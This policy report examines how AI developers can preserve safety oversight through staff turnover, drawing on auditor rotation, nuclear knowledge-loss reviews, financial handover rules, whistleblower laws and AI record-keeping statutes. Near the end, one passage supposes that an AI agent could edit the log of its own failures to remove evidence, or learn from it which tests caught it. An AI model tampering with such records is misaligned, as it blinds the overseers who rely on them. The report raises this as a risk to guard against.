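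| Have a central body assign and pay the auditor | Freedom from the client's fee | The auditor may arrive knowing little about the lab |

Rotation works best when staff don't all leave together. Suppose an evaluator keeps six people at a lab and each serves for three years. If it replaces two of them every year, at least four always have a year or more of experience there. If it replaces all six every third year, the average experience over time is the same, but the whole team is new to the lab after each changeover. The Chinese evidence suggests a further benefit of staggering, since each departing evaluator knows that a colleague will soon examine her judgements.

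This doesn't address the firm's wish to keep the client. Changing firms addresses that, but the Italian evidence suggests that quality suffers for a while afterward. A few months of joint work would shorten that period, particularly if both firms first assessed the same model separately and then compared their conclusions. The outgoing firm would have to explain its doubts as well as hand over its results, and the lab would have to let the two firms share confidential material.

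Central assignment has the strongest experimental support, but that support comes from Gujarat, where many audit firms could do a fairly standard job. Only a handful of evaluators can judge a dangerous AI model. If a central body drew one at random every year, it would often send biologists to assess cybersecurity and waste most of what each team had learned. It could instead match evaluators to labs by expertise, appoint them for a single term of four or five years, and pay them from a fund to which all the labs contribute. Labs could object to an evaluator with a conflict of interest but could not dismiss one for a harsh report.

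A government body could run the fund and would have the authority that METR lacks, but it could be as exposed to political change as the American centre for testing AI. An independent body with a fixed budget might be safer, though the labs would have to agree to it or a law would have to require it.

Random rechecks would be easier to start with, because they do not require redesigning the market. Suppose an evaluator reports the results of 30 tests for a lab, five of them badly wrong, and a second evaluator repeats six of the tests, chosen at random. The second evaluator has about a 70% chance of repeating at least one of the tests with a wrong result. As in Gujarat, the first evaluator would know about the rechecks in advance but not which results they would cover.

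## Records, handovers and knowledge-loss reviews

A second evaluator can repeat a test only if the first one wrote down how they ran it. Anyone who takes over a risk threshold or an unfinished investigation similarly depends on their predecessor's records. Nuclear operators, banks and audit firms have procedures for passing on knowledge before people leave, and an AI developer could copy most of them cheaply. However, there is less evidence that these procedures work than their wide use suggests.

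### Scoring each post

Nuclear operators expect to lose many experienced engineers to retirement, so they try to identify in advance whose departure would hurt most. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a power company owned by the US government, has used one method at its three nuclear plants and head office, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) recommends it to others. Under the IAEA's 2017 guide, *Knowledge Loss Risk Management in Nuclear Organizations*, managers give each employee an attrition score for how soon they are likely to leave and a position score for how hard their knowledge would be to replace.

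| Score | Attrition: likely departure | Position: difficulty of replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | This calendar year or the next financial year | Critical, unique and undocumented; 3–5 years of training and experience; no replacement ready |
| 4 | Within the third year | Critical, with some documents or some duplication at other sites; 2–4 years |
| 3 | Within the fourth year | Important, but documented or known to colleagues; recruits can learn it in 1–2 years |
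| 2 | Within the fifth year | Procedural, with clear and current instructions; less than a year |
| 1 | In the sixth year or later | Common; recruits need little extra training |

The manager multiplies the two scores. If the result is 20 or more, the company should act immediately, which includes planning how to pass on the person's knowledge and giving a successor time to work beside her. At 16, the company should plan how and when to replace her. From 10 to 15, it should look ahead to filling the post, and below 10 it only needs to decide whether she would have to be replaced.

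In an invented example, the head of biological evaluations at an AI developer has told her manager that she may leave within a year to start a company, so her attrition score is 5. Her position score could be 5, because nobody else knows why the team threw out one of last spring's results, or 3, because a good biologist could learn the job in about 18 months. The manager settles on 4, since some of her methods are in writing and a colleague can run half of the tests. Her total is 5 × 4 = 20, just enough for the top band. The IAEA advises managers to check one another's position scores, because they tend to treat their best performers as irreplaceable.

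The company then writes a plan that lists what she knows, who will capture it and by when. A trained interviewer might ask her about the discarded result, while the colleague shadows her through the next evaluation and meets the outside virologists who grade the model's answers. If the colleague can then run every test, her departure would do less damage, so the position score falls to 3 and the total to 15, even though she is as likely to leave as before.

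Because the scores are multiplied, an irreplaceable person who seems likely to stay for six years gets 5 × 1 = 5, the same as an easily replaced person who is about to leave. The IAEA partly corrects for this by recommending a plan for anyone with a position score of 5, since people also leave unexpectedly. The attrition scale would need bigger changes at an AI lab. OpenAI's safety heads have had a median tenure of about ten months, so nearly all of them would have scored 5 for attrition, and their totals would have been five times their position scores. A lab could measure attrition in months, or ignore it and rank people by position score alone.

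Scoring people individually also misses the risk that several will leave together. Two testers who can do each other's jobs might each get a 3 for position, but a competitor could hire both. Contractors are easy to overlook too, although the *Nuclear Engineering Knowledge Management Standard* (2024) from Eskom, the South African power company, extends its reviews to outside suppliers.

The IAEA says that many nuclear organisations have used the method successfully, but its guide does not compare plants that used the method with plants that did not. The IAEA also admits that "implementation is often a weak point". It suggests that a company might count its programme a success if it completes more than 80% of its plans. Meeting that target would show that the interviews took place, but not that anyone could now do the job.

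A quicker version has employees judge where else their knowledge exists. Its five-step scale rises from documented knowledge that several colleagues share to undocumented knowledge that nobody else in the company or industry has. The scale suits AI labs well because they can hire people with general testing skill, but not people who already know the lab's past decisions.

### Named responsibilities in UK finance

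Knowledge-loss reviews work best with months of warning. UK financial rules are also meant to handle sudden departures. The Senior Managers and Certification Regime began in 2016 and had spread across the financial sector by 2019. Regulators must approve the people in a firm's most senior posts, and the firm must name which of them is responsible for certain tasks, such as preventing criminals from using the firm.

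The Financial Conduct Authority, one of the regime's two regulators, also covers handovers in *SYSC 25.9 Handover procedures and material*. A firm must take all reasonable steps to ensure that a new senior manager and her own managers have, from her first day, the information she could reasonably expect to need. The firm must have a written policy on how it will do this and keep records of what it did.

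The accompanying guidance is more useful than most advice on handovers because it specifies which information gets lost. The handover material should cover possible rule breaches and any unresolved concerns that a regulator has raised. It should identify which problems to deal with first, and include "judgement and opinion, not just facts and figures". The firm should get the outgoing manager to contribute, perhaps by writing a handover certificate, though the FCA accepts that this will sometimes be impractical.

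Someone who has died or fallen seriously ill cannot write a handover certificate. TISA, a UK financial industry body, reports in *SMCR Handover Procedures, Living Will (December 2019)* that the most common solution is for senior managers to keep a "living will", a document they update often with the state of current problems. A living will might have helped the successor of the Credit Suisse risk manager who died in an accident. It would also help a lab that dismisses someone and removes her access the same day.

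The regime also limits temporary cover. A firm can use an unapproved stand-in for up to 12 weeks if a senior manager is temporarily away or leaves unexpectedly. Until April 2026 the firm had to get a replacement approved within that time, and in 2023 around 40% of respondents to an official discussion paper thought the rule gave firms too little help, according to Burges Salmon's *Time's up*. Under the FCA's *SUP 10C.3A The 12-week rule* (2026), the firm now only has to apply within 12 weeks, and the stand-in can stay until the regulator decides. In one official example, a firm withdraws its first candidate and applies for another in week nine, and the stand-in serves for 17 weeks. Since the regulator has three months to decide, cover could last about 25 weeks, or longer if the firm contests a refusal.

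Firms may not use the rule for departures they could have foreseen, such as an agreed retirement or the end of a fixed-term contract. They must also give the absent manager's named responsibilities to an approved senior manager, rather than an unapproved stand-in, so that a regulator can always find out who holds them.

When OpenAI's Preparedness team had no named head, the company said that several teams were sharing the work. Under the UK's Senior Managers & Certification Regime, a bank could not have given that answer about a named responsibility. But the regime depends on a regulator that can approve people, and no AI regulator seems to have that power. The evidence that the regime works is also mostly opinion. The FCA's *Senior Managers & Certification Regime Review* (2026) reports that respondents broadly agree the regime is effective, but it does not measure whether successors know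 more than they would without the regime.

### What one auditor must tell the next

A lab that changes outside evaluators could borrow from the rules for financial auditors. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets these rules for auditors of listed companies. Its standard *AS 2610* requires a new auditor to question the previous one before finally accepting the job. The new auditor must ask about the integrity of the company's managers, any disagreements with them over accounting or auditing, and what the previous auditor told the company's audit committee about fraud, illegal acts or weak controls. The new auditor must also ask why the previous auditor thinks the company is changing firms.

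The client must permit this conversation. If it refuses, the new auditor must ask why and consider what the refusal implies. The old auditor should answer promptly and fully, and must say so if a lawsuit or something similar prevents a full answer. The new auditor should also ask for the old one's working papers, though the old firm decides how much to show. The new auditor still has to gather her own evidence and is solely responsible for her conclusions, which makes her less likely to repeat the old auditor's mistakes.

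The EU's audit regulation requires an outgoing audit firm to give its successor access to its earlier reports to the audit committee, and to be able to prove to the authorities that it did so. Audit firms must also rotate their senior staff gradually, as individuals rather than as a whole team.

An AI developer could put similar terms in its contracts with evaluators now. The question about disagreements would be especially valuable, because a published evaluation may leave out an argument that the evaluator lost. Access to working papers would also help where the developer has redacted most of the evidence, provided the new evaluator could see the unredacted files. Without these terms, a developer could replace a critical evaluator with one who doesn't know about the criticism.

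### Writing down a release decision

A decision log is a running record of important choices and the reasons for them. Meeting minutes often record only what was decided. A log entry for a model release should let a stranger reopen the decision without having to find anyone who took part in it. The table uses an invented release to show what such an entry would need.

| Part of the entry | Example |
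|---|---|
| Decision | Release version 3.2 to paying customers on 4 March, without web browsing |
| People | The chief executive decided; the safety panel had voted five to one in favour |
| Evidence | Links to the raw results of 14 evaluations, with software versions and settings |
| Evidence set aside | A low score for hacking, because a tool crashed in a third of the runs |
| Weakest assumption | Nobody will find a reliable way past the biology filter within a month |
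| Objection | "We have only tested the filter in English" |
| Reply and condition | The head of safeguards will test it in Spanish and Mandarin by 1 April |
| Reasons to reopen | Five successful attacks on the filter in a week, or a missed condition |

Companies are probably most likely to leave rejected evidence out of their records, because it no longer seems relevant. But a successor who finds the low hacking score in an old file needs to know that it came from a broken tool. The condition should be assigned to a post as well as a named person, so that it passes to the next head of safeguards if the current one leaves.

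Dissenters should write their own objections, because the person who overruled them will tend to make the objections sound weaker in a summary. A dissent record can also preserve some of the standing that a head of safety normally takes with her when she leaves. If the log shows that her team's objections were often correct, her successor can cite it. But some people will object to everything to protect themselves, and others will say nothing to avoid a permanent record of having been wrong.

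While a log covers one decision at a time, a safety case is a structured argument that a whole system is safe enough for a particular use. It begins with a main claim, such as that releasing a model will not materially help anyone make a biological weapon. Narrower claims support the main one, for example that the model lacks certain skills even when experts try hard to draw them out, that a filter blocks most dangerous requests, and that staff close the accounts of people who keep trying. Each narrower claim rests on evidence. If someone later defeats the filter, a newcomer can see which conclusions depended on it and whether the remaining evidence is enough.

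This makes a safety case useful for continuity, as long as somebody keeps it up to date. But the people who write it usually want the release to go ahead, and they choose which claims to include. A missing claim can be harder to notice when the rest of the argument fits together neatly. The reader still needs enough experience to ask about dangers the case leaves out.

### What AI rules make companies keep

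Companies that sign the EU's code of practice and developers covered by California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) already have to document some of this. The table draws on the code's safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), and the text of the California law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

| | EU code, safety chapter | California's SB 53 |
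|---|---|---|
| Tests and safeguards | Detailed descriptions, kept for at least 10 years after the model goes on the market | Public summaries of risk assessments at release, from large developers |
| Decisions | Keep track of key decisions about risk | Publish any material change to the safety framework, with reasons, within 30 days |
| Serious incidents | Nine kinds of information, including root causes and connected near misses; kept for at least five years | A short report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
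| Redactions | Companies may remove sensitive details from published summaries | Describe and justify redactions; keep the full information for five years |

California's rule on framework changes helps continuity because a successor can read why the company moved a threshold. OpenAI should have to publish such reasons if its rewrite of the Preparedness Framework changes it materially. But the law has no general requirement to keep raw test results or record who objected to a release. It also doesn't count a model as a frontier model unless it was trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, however capable it is. An earlier California bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have made developers keep their full safety protocols, including dated revisions, for five years after withdrawing a model, according to LegiPlex's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence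 Models Act*.

The EU code requires much more, particularly about incidents. A company must set out the chain of events, its own response, and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. It must send a first report within two to 15 days, depending on the harm, and a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident.

The code is weaker on decisions. The 10-year rule clearly covers technical descriptions, but the code sets no separate period for keeping track of key decisions. Companies also need not keep that information in one place and may compile it when the EU's AI Office asks. This saves some paperwork, but by the time the office asks, the people who could find and explain the documents may have left. Neither set of rules requires a handover when the person responsible for a model's safety changes.

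### AI systems as institutional memory

AI can make old records much easier to use. A new tester could ask a search assistant why the company rejected a safeguard in 2024 and within seconds get an answer drawn from thousands of files. AI agents can also keep notes as they work, which may capture reasons that busy people would not write down.

*Memory as Infrastructure* (Helwig, 2026) describes eight months of work on a single software project of about 633,000 lines of code, which Helwig developed with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. When a conversation grows too long, Claude Code replaces earlier parts with a summary. Helwig found that after such a summary "the plan survives, the *why* does not", and likened the agent to a developer who is replaced every time. Early in the project, the agent proposed building the same component in three consecutive sessions, although it already existed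 and the agent had the documents describing it each time.

More reminders did not solve this. At one stage, warnings about outdated claims appeared on roughly four in five of the requests where they might have been relevant, so often that readers learned to skip them. Helwig then set the system to respond only when a record closely matched the request. In a ten-day trial, it responded to three of 68 prompts, and he considered all three responses relevant. Selecting what to store also mattered. The software proposed storing 340 decisions and failed approaches, but only 106 passed review.

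He also had the agent rank its sources. The running code came first, then facts the agent had established that day, then old documents, and the agent had to check anything from an old document before acting on it. A lab could treat its safety records the same way. If someone noted in March that a filter blocks a certain attack, staff should rerun the attack before relying on the note.

The memory system could also break without anyone noticing, so Helwig added automatic checks, which recorded 85 failures in about 79,000 operations over two months. A broken search could be dangerous for an oversight team, because the team could take an empty result to mean that no earlier incident had occurred. Helwig's evidence is more useful for learning how such memory fails than for judging how much it helps, because it comes from one project with no comparison group, and he and the agent built the system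 they were assessing.

Good retrieval still needs people who can recognise a wrong answer. Suppose an assistant answers 95% of questions about past decisions correctly, and a release review depends on 20 such answers. The chance that all 20 are right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If an experienced colleague catches four out of five mistakes, the chance that no mistake gets through rises to about 82%. A company that sees how well the assistant and the colleague work together might conclude that it no longer needs the colleague, but without the colleague the chance would fall back to 36%.

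Automated risk reviews make this temptation stronger. In a simple version, a product team fills in a form about a new feature, and an AI system compares the answers with past rulings and either approves the feature or refers it to a person. The system would be fast and probably more consistent than a tired reviewer. But junior staff learn to judge difficult cases partly by working through easy ones, so after a few years the company may have nobody who can judge the difficult ones. By then, the system would also have made many of the past rulings itself, so an early mistake could become a precedent.

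In Meta's own tests, its AI content reviewers made fewer mistakes than people did. But an employee with a problem could no longer find the right team. Approving new products is harder to automate safely than judging posts because there is often no agreed answer to check decisions against.

A company could keep some of its reviewing skill by having people review a random sample of cases without seeing the system's decisions. If the system handles 1,000 cases a year and wrongly approves 20, a 5% sample has about a 64% chance of including at least one of them. The sample would also give the reviewers 50 cases a year to practise on.

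AI labs have an extra reason to be careful with records, because the AI system that keeps them may also be the one under review. An agent that can edit the log of its own failures could remove evidence, and even read-only access could show it which tests caught those failures. Labs should at least keep an unalterable copy of the log and restrict which records their agents can see.

### Why records go unused

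Making records easier to find helps only if someone looks. Credit Suisse's auditors had recorded what went wrong with Malachite, and the bank still made similar mistakes with Archegos. People under pressure to launch a model have little time to read old reports, especially if they don't know that a relevant one exists. Helwig's agent had the right documents and still did not use them. His project rules now require it to consult a list of existing components before proposing a new one. A lab could similarly require someone to list the open conditions from the previous release, and what happened to each, before a new release review starts.

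Legal caution keeps much of what a successor most needs out of written records. An honest sentence such as "we are not sure this filter works" may look bad in a lawsuit, so a lawyer may advise saying it in a meeting instead. Auditors have the same worry, and the PCAOB standard includes a sample letter in which the new auditor agrees not to say whether the old auditor did its job properly, in return for wider access to the old auditor's files. SB 53 could also discourage companies from writing things down, because it bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, but a nervous company may still write less. Keeping reports confidential can help, and SB 53 exempts incident reports to the state from California's public records law.

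Even a frank record that everyone reads will leave out tacit knowledge. An experienced tester may sense that a model is holding back without being able to explain why. The IAEA suggests filming people at work, having successors shadow them, and rehiring retired staff for short periods to teach. It also notes that teaching someone directly leaves no record for the next person, so a company may need both direct teaching and recordings.

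Labs can find many of the gaps in their records before anyone leaves by asking a newcomer to repeat an old evaluation using only its files. Where the newcomer gets stuck, the person who ran the evaluation can still explain what they did.

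## Protecting the post, retaining staff and disclosing departures

Good records help very little if a company leaves a safety post empty, or if its chief executive can remove the person in that post after an unwelcome finding. Banking guidelines, privacy law and company law already contain several remedies for these problems that an AI developer or a legislature could copy. Most cost little, but they limit a company's freedom to reorganise, and AI labs reorganise often.

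### Making a safety leader harder to remove

Someone whose job is to object to launches needs to know that she won't lose the post for objecting. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Corporate governance* (2026) tries to give chief risk officers at banks this assurance. Under its guidelines, the bank's board or the board's risk committee should approve the officer's appointment, dismissal, pay and budget, and any other change to the position. The officer should be able to meet the board or committee without other executives present. If the bank removes the officer, it should disclose this publicly and discuss the reasons with its supervisor.

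The phrase about other changes would matter at an AI lab. Four of the nine former heads of OpenAI's safety teams moved to other jobs inside the company, and a rule covering only dismissals would have missed those moves. If the board had approved a budget for Superalignment, the team's heads might also have been able to take their complaint about computing power to the board.

The evidence for having risk officers report to the board is stronger than the evidence for requiring the board's approval to remove them. Banks whose risk officers reported to the board did better in the 2007–08 crisis, but the study that found this did not test whether requiring board approval protects anyone from dismissal. A board that trusts its chief executive may approve whatever the executive proposes. The Basel Committee's text is also guidance, which each country applies as it sees fit.

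EU privacy law goes further by protecting the person directly. Many organisations must appoint a data protection officer to check how they handle personal data. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), as quoted in the CJEU's *X-FAB Dresden* (2023), bars the organisation from telling the officer how to do this work and from dismissing or penalising her for doing it. She reports directly to the highest level of management and may be an employee or work under a service contract.

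An employer can still dismiss an officer by giving another reason. Germany makes this harder by requiring a just cause for any dismissal, even one unrelated to the officer's work. The EU's top court accepted such national rules, according to SCL's *CJEU rules on dismissal of a data protection officer under the GDPR*. Wiggin reports that in an earlier German case, lower courts decided that a company restructuring was not a just cause. A similar rule would have a large effect on AI labs, where safety posts often end in a reorganisation.

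These protections have limits, because under the court's rulings a country may not protect an officer who is no longer qualified or who fails to do the job, according to Mondaq's *DPOs dismissal conflicts of interest under the EU GDPR CJEU ruling*. The compensation can also be small. Chambers' *Three months protection indemnity for a dismissed DPO* describes a Belgian officer whose employer dismissed him, citing professional shortcomings. He claimed three months' salary for the loss of his protected post, plus 17 weeks' salary for unreasonable dismissal. Three months of the salary OpenAI advertised for its head of preparedness would be about $139,000, which wouldn't deter a company of that size.

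An equivalent for a lab's head of safety would have to start with the job's duties, because a lab can abolish a title or divide it among several people, as OpenAI did with preparedness. The board would list the duties, such as recommending for or against a release, and keep a named person responsible for each one, much as the UK's Senior Managers regime does for banks. It would also list acceptable reasons for removal, including incompetence and misconduct. A reorganisation could count too, but only if the board had first approved who would take over each duty.

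The conversation with a supervisor is the hardest part to copy, because nobody supervises AI labs as closely as examiners supervise banks. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill on the most advanced AI models, would provide a partial substitute by requiring large developers to hire an outside auditor every year. The audit would have to cover the "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" who carry out the company's safety framework. An auditor could then ask why a post was empty, although the bill would not stop a company from removing the person who held it. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the bill went to two House committees on 23 July 2026.

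Strong legal protection can make a head of safety who has grown too close to the product teams, or whose knowledge is out of date, as hard to remove as a good one. A fixed term of perhaps four years would limit how long such a person stayed. A chief executive could also get around the protection by leaving a head of safety in the post and no longer inviting her to meetings, which is harder for a board to notice than a dismissal. And a cautious company might fill a protected post with someone unlikely to use the protection.

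### Reporting departures and empty posts

Outsiders often learn about changes in a lab's safety teams by accident. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela's move out of OpenAI's Preparedness team became public through LinkedIn, and in August 2026 OpenAI and the *Financial Times* disagreed about whether the team still existed.

Company law has stricter rules for the departure of an auditor. Under the UK's Companies Act 2006, an auditor who leaves a listed company, bank or insurer must state the reasons in writing. The company must send this statement to shareholders unless it persuades a court that the auditor is using it to publicise something defamatory. A US listed company has four business days to report a change of auditor to the Securities and Exchange Commission. It must say whether the auditor resigned or was dismissed, and describe any disagreements over accounting or auditing in roughly the previous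 two years. It must also ask the former auditor for a letter stating whether it agrees with this account, and the letter becomes public.

That letter is probably the most useful part to copy, because a company's explanation of a departure will usually be bland. But an audit firm has lawyers and many other clients, while a safety researcher may need a reference from the company she is contradicting, so she should be free not to write a letter.

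A requirement for labs to disclose departures would work better for facts than for people's reasons for leaving. A lab could easily report that its head of safety left on 3 March, that the post has been empty for ten weeks, and who has taken over each duty. It could also report how many people its safety teams gained and lost. It would have to report these numbers separately from company-wide figures, where heavy losses on the safety teams may not show, as happened at OpenAI in 2024.

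Reasons for leaving are much harder to report. People leave because of illness, family problems or allegations they deny, and in a team of six everyone would know who the report was about. Ryan Beiermeister and OpenAI still give incompatible accounts of her dismissal, and a form asking for the reason would not have settled the disagreement. A law could require a company to state only whether the person leaving had raised a safety concern in writing during the previous year, and whether that concern was still open. A regulator would not learn why the person left, but would know which departures to look into.

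There seems to be no direct evidence on how such a duty would affect safety teams. Complying would take a few hours of paperwork. The most likely way for it to backfire is that companies would keep a team's name while gradually emptying the team, or appoint a permanent "acting" head. Investors might also react badly to reported departures, which would give a company a reason not to hire people who seem likely to resign in protest.

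Congress could build on the FRONTIER Act, which would require large developers to file a yearly statement naming three people whom officials can contact, and to update it by the date of any material change. Developers that failed to file would face a penalty of $10,000 a day. The statement would not cover safety posts, but Congress could add a line for the name of the head of safety and the length of any vacancy.

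### Protection for people who speak up

A departing researcher may know about a danger her employer has not fixed. Both the law and her contract affect whether she can safely report it. California's SB 53 is the main AI-specific protection in force, and the main federal proposal is the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025.

| | SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
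|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | Bill |
| Who can report a danger that breaks no law | Employees who handle the risk of serious safety incidents | Employees and independent contractors |
| How serious the danger must be | Could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in one incident | "Substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security |
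| Who can receive the report | California's attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or certain colleagues able to act | The US attorney general, regulators, law enforcement, Congress, and managers or colleagues able to act |
| Former employees | Not mentioned | Covered |
| Staff of outside evaluators | Not covered | Not covered against the lab they are testing |

Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed who was eligible for protection, and a California Assembly analysis lists the removal of contractors among the changes. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, any employee can still report that a company has broken the law, for instance by misleading the public about catastrophic risk. But it is unclear which employees may report a danger that breaks no law. A court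 could include everyone who works on information security or only part of the safety team.

The law's text, as FindLaw reproduces it, refers to a "covered employee" throughout. An employee dismissed for an earlier report could presumably sue, but this section doesn't clearly protect someone who reports only after leaving. It is also unclear whether the ban on contracts that prevent reporting applies to an agreement signed on departure, which is how OpenAI formerly imposed its non-disparagement terms.

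SB 53 does more for continuity while people are still employed. A large developer must give covered employees an anonymous way to report a danger internally, update the person who reported it every month, and share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors every quarter. The board could therefore still know about a concern after both the employee and her manager had left. However, LawAI points out that an employee can use the channel if she acts in good faith, but is protected from retaliation only if she has reasonable cause for her belief. If her identity becomes known and her evidence turns out to be weak, she may have no claim under this section of the law.

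An employee who sues has a fairly good chance in theory. Once she shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. The state's penalty is only $10,000 per violation, although she can also seek damages and a court order.

The federal bill is stronger in most respects. It gives a complainant at least six years to bring a claim and, if she wins, her job back and double back pay. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but found several weaknesses. One is that a report about a danger may be protected only if the company failed to "appropriately respond" to it. The bill does not define that phrase, so a company could point to almost any response. Another is that courts have not settled whether back pay includes shares an employee had not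 yet earned. A researcher who earned $300,000 a year might receive $600,000 for a year out of work, but those shares could be worth several times as much.

Neither law includes private evaluators such as METR in its list of recipients. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three researchers over information they had allegedly shared with an outside safety organisation. They might have had no protection under either law, even if they had been describing a catastrophic danger. An evaluator's employees may also lack protection, because the lab they want to report does not employ them.

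The history of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which protected employees of listed companies who reported fraud, suggests that these definitions matter a great deal. According to Gitau and colleagues, two of the act's sponsors complained that officials had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the whistleblower worked for a subsidiary. Congress added subsidiaries in 2010, and the Supreme Court confirmed in 2014 that the act also covered contractors' employees. This is evidence that narrow wording can defeat a whistleblower law, but it doesn't establish how many accidents or frauds a well-written one prevents.

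Progress in Congress has been uneven. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, report that Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The US House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a draft from the same month, had a section on whistleblowers. The FRONTIER Act, which came out of the same wider effort according to Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), has no such section.

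That omission could weaken the California law. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new substantive transparency, auditing and incident-reporting obligations on developers. If courts applied that ban to SB 53's reporting duties, employees could no longer report a breach of those duties as a violation of state law. Grassley's bill would protect people who reported breaches of the new federal rules, but only if Congress passed it as well.

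Whistleblower protection also has a downside for companies, since a mistaken report can reveal sensitive information and take months to investigate. A company worried about this might tell its safety staff less, which would make them worse at their ordinary work.

### Pay that keeps people without buying them

Retention pay is meant to keep employees who have learned the job and then receive a better offer. AI labs mostly rely on shares that employees earn over several years and lose if they leave early. This can work well, but it also gives safety staff a financial stake in the decisions they review.

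Suppose a lab grants its head of safety $2 million in shares, a quarter of which she earns each year. If the share price triples during the first year, the three quarters she has not yet earned are worth $4.5 million, which gives her a strong reason to stay. But if delaying a launch would cut the company's value by 10%, recommending the delay would cost her $450,000.

Her shares do give her some reason to prevent accidents, because an accident could ruin the company. Suppose the launch has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that makes the shares worthless. Her expected loss from launching is 1% of $4.5 million, or $45,000, a tenth of what the delay would cost her. This calculation leaves out the people the disaster would harm. She may well recommend the delay anyway, but her pay gives her a reason not to, and that reason gets stronger as the company grows.

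The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision advises banks to set the pay of risk, compliance and audit staff independently of the business they oversee, and to judge them mainly on their own objectives. A lab could follow this advice by replacing some of her shares with a fixed cash sum, such as $1.5 million after three years in the post. That would give her a reason to stay that doesn't depend on the next launch. It would cost the lab more up front, and a young company may prefer to pay in shares. She might also prefer shares if she expected the price to triple again.

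Deferred cash also has dangers. Banks often delay part of the pay of people who take large risks, and cancel or reclaim it if things go badly. A chief executive who could cancel a safety leader's deferred pay could use that power to punish her for objecting. A committee of independent directors should therefore make that decision, and only for misconduct. Any payment that rewards staying also makes it more expensive to resign on principle. Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in shares to keep his right to speak, according to Sayidali and colleagues, but many people would not have done so.

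There is little evidence that retention pay improves oversight. The study of US bank holding companies treated a chief risk officer's pay as a sign of her power, not as a way to keep her. The Gujarat experiment provides stronger evidence, but for making a reviewer's pay independent of the people she reviews rather than for paying her to stay.

Money also won't keep people who leave for other reasons. Some, like Candela, want to return to hands-on work, and they might stay if technical specialists could reach senior pay and status without managing a team. The drawback is modest, but a lab that promotes its best testers into non-management roles needs to find good managers elsewhere.

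Public bodies cannot offer shares and often cannot raise salaries freely. Even the American AI centre could afford to pay a few scarce specialists more. Paying a dozen people an extra $100,000 each would take $1.2 million of its $10 million budget. But the FDIC already sets its own pay outside the general federal scale, and its New York office still struggled to fill its large-bank posts. Some examiners left for easier jobs at the same grade, so an agency may get more from a supplement for its hardest posts than from raising everyone's pay.

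### Deputies, staggered terms and outside copies

Even a well-paid and well-protected head of safety may fall ill or take another job. A deputy who attends the same meetings and knows the same open concerns can take over that day, though this means paying a second senior salary. Credit Suisse had no such deputy when the head of its risk unit died.

If the head and deputy each have a 30% chance of leaving in a given year, and decide independently, the lab has a 9% chance of losing both that year. But they may leave together, as Superalignment's two heads did. A deputy from a different background, who reports to the board on some matters, might be less likely to leave for the same reason as the head. But if the chief executive chooses the next head, a deputy who hopes for the job could be a weaker critic.

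Staggered terms do a similar job for committees. Suppose a board has a safety committee of five directors who serve five-year terms. If all the terms end together, a single round of appointments can replace everyone who remembers why the committee set a condition. If one term ends each year, four experienced members remain to brief the newcomer. A chief executive who wanted a friendlier majority would have to wait for three terms to end, which takes at least two years. Staggering protects continuity and independence, but a committee that has become complacent also takes longer to replace.

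The Basel Committee recommends a risk committee with an independent chair, a majority of independent members, and some members with experience managing risk. It also suggests occasionally rotating the members and chair. The evidence from banks on independent directors and risk committees is mixed, and a committee can give false comfort, as Credit Suisse's committee on risky clients did.

Knowledge held only inside a company can be lost through that company's decisions, but an outside body can keep a copy. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed verifier, which would keep its full reports and supporting material for at least five years. The record-keeping rules for the yearly compliance audit are weaker. A developer could restrict the auditor's note-taking and stop it from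 keeping documents, so the next auditor might inherit very little. These restrictions serve security, because each extra copy gives attackers another target. A lab could reduce that risk by providing a copy that includes the decisions, objections and open conditions but omits sensitive test details.

### Which remedies have the best evidence

None of these remedies has been tested at an AI lab. The table ranks them by the strength of the evidence from elsewhere, strongest first. The order of the last three is largely a matter of judgement.

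| Remedy | Best evidence | Can a lab adopt it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Separate reviewers' pay from the business | A randomised experiment with outside auditors, which combined several changes | Yes |
| Have the head of safety report to the board, which must approve her removal | Comparisons of banks, for the reporting line only | Yes, except for review by a supervisor |
| Deputies and staggered terms | Studies of changes of audit partner, and individual failures at banks and regulators | Yes |
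| Whistleblower protection | The early failures of a narrowly worded law | Partly |
| Reports of departures and vacancies | Similar rules for auditors, with no test on safety teams | Partly |
| Retention payments | Little direct evidence, and higher pay did not fill the FDIC's posts | Yes, but public bodies may need new legal powers |

A board could adopt the first three measures within weeks, but it could drop them when they became inconvenient. Putting them in the company's founding documents would make them harder to drop. Only a law can give former employees a claim in court against any lab, or make all labs report vacancies in the same way. Until such a law passes, a lab could promise in its contracts with employees, contractors and evaluators not to take action, even after the contract ends, against anyone who reports a serious danger to a regulator.
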